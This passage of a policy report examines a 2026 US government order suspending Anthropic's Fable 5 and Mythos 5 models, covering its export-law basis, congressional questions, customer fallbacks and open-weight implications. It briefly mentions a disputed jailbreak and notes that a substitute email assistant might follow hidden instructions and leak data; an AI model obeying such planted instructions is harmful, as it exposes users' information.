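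The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The government issued it through a type of letter used to require a single company to get a licence for an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

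Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether rival and open-weight models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria and which officials would determine the model's return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). These are sensible questions for any withdrawal, including one that a company imposes on itself.

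Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the order, denies in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was any real jailbreak, but holds that the White House needs this power and that Anthropic should have taken the model down. That position is reasonable in an emergency, because a pause of a few days would have given both sides time to examine the report and would have been less disruptive than the 18 days that followed. But a developer can reasonably refuse an open-ended pause if nobody tells it what to fix. An emergency power that lapsed after a week unless the government gave its reasons to a court or an independent reviewer would meet both concerns.

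### What customers lost and what they fell back on

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), Gartner judged the immediate impact on organisations to be small because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Business customers could use Fable 5 in Copilot only if an administrator had turned it on. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in Copilot on 12 June, but Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

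An older model from the same developer was therefore the easiest fallback. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), by the software platform Cosmic, describes how some of the platform's customers' automated workflows switched to Opus 4.8. Cosmic offered Fable 5 again on 1 July, but those workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 until someone switched them back. The account shows that the work continued, but it does not show that the work was as good.

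Gartner recommended choosing a substitute for each task according to the risk, rather than relying on automatic switching. It also advised pausing tasks for which lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. An email assistant's substitute, for example, might follow hidden instructions more often than the original, so an automatic switch could prevent an outage but cause a leak. Gartner warned that if the withdrawn model was used for its special abilities, the work may go back to people.

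Losing Mythos 5 mattered more for specialist users. The government's order cut off parts of the US National Security Agency, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), so some of the government's own analysts lost a tool for finding security flaws. One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

Customers abroad had no say in the decision. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in countries including Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands called access to such models critical infrastructure and wanted more control over it. A second American provider would protect these customers from one company's outage but not from an order that covered both providers. Gartner notes that most business contracts did not provide for a government suspension,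 so customers should check what their own contracts entitle them to if it happens again.

### The same order for an open-weight model

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped the company from distributing more copies. But the copies downloaded in the first three days would have kept running, and Anthropic could not have added the new classifier to them on 1 July.

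According to Harvard Law Review, giving access to weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules, so the government would have a clearer case for controlling weights than for controlling a hosted model's answers. But the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and that exemption might cover weights once they are public. If so, the government's authority would be strongest before publication, when an order could still prevent copies from being made.

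Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon researchers' results in Anthropic's tests. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone with a copy of Kimi could still use it to repair code or to look for vulnerabilities to exploit.
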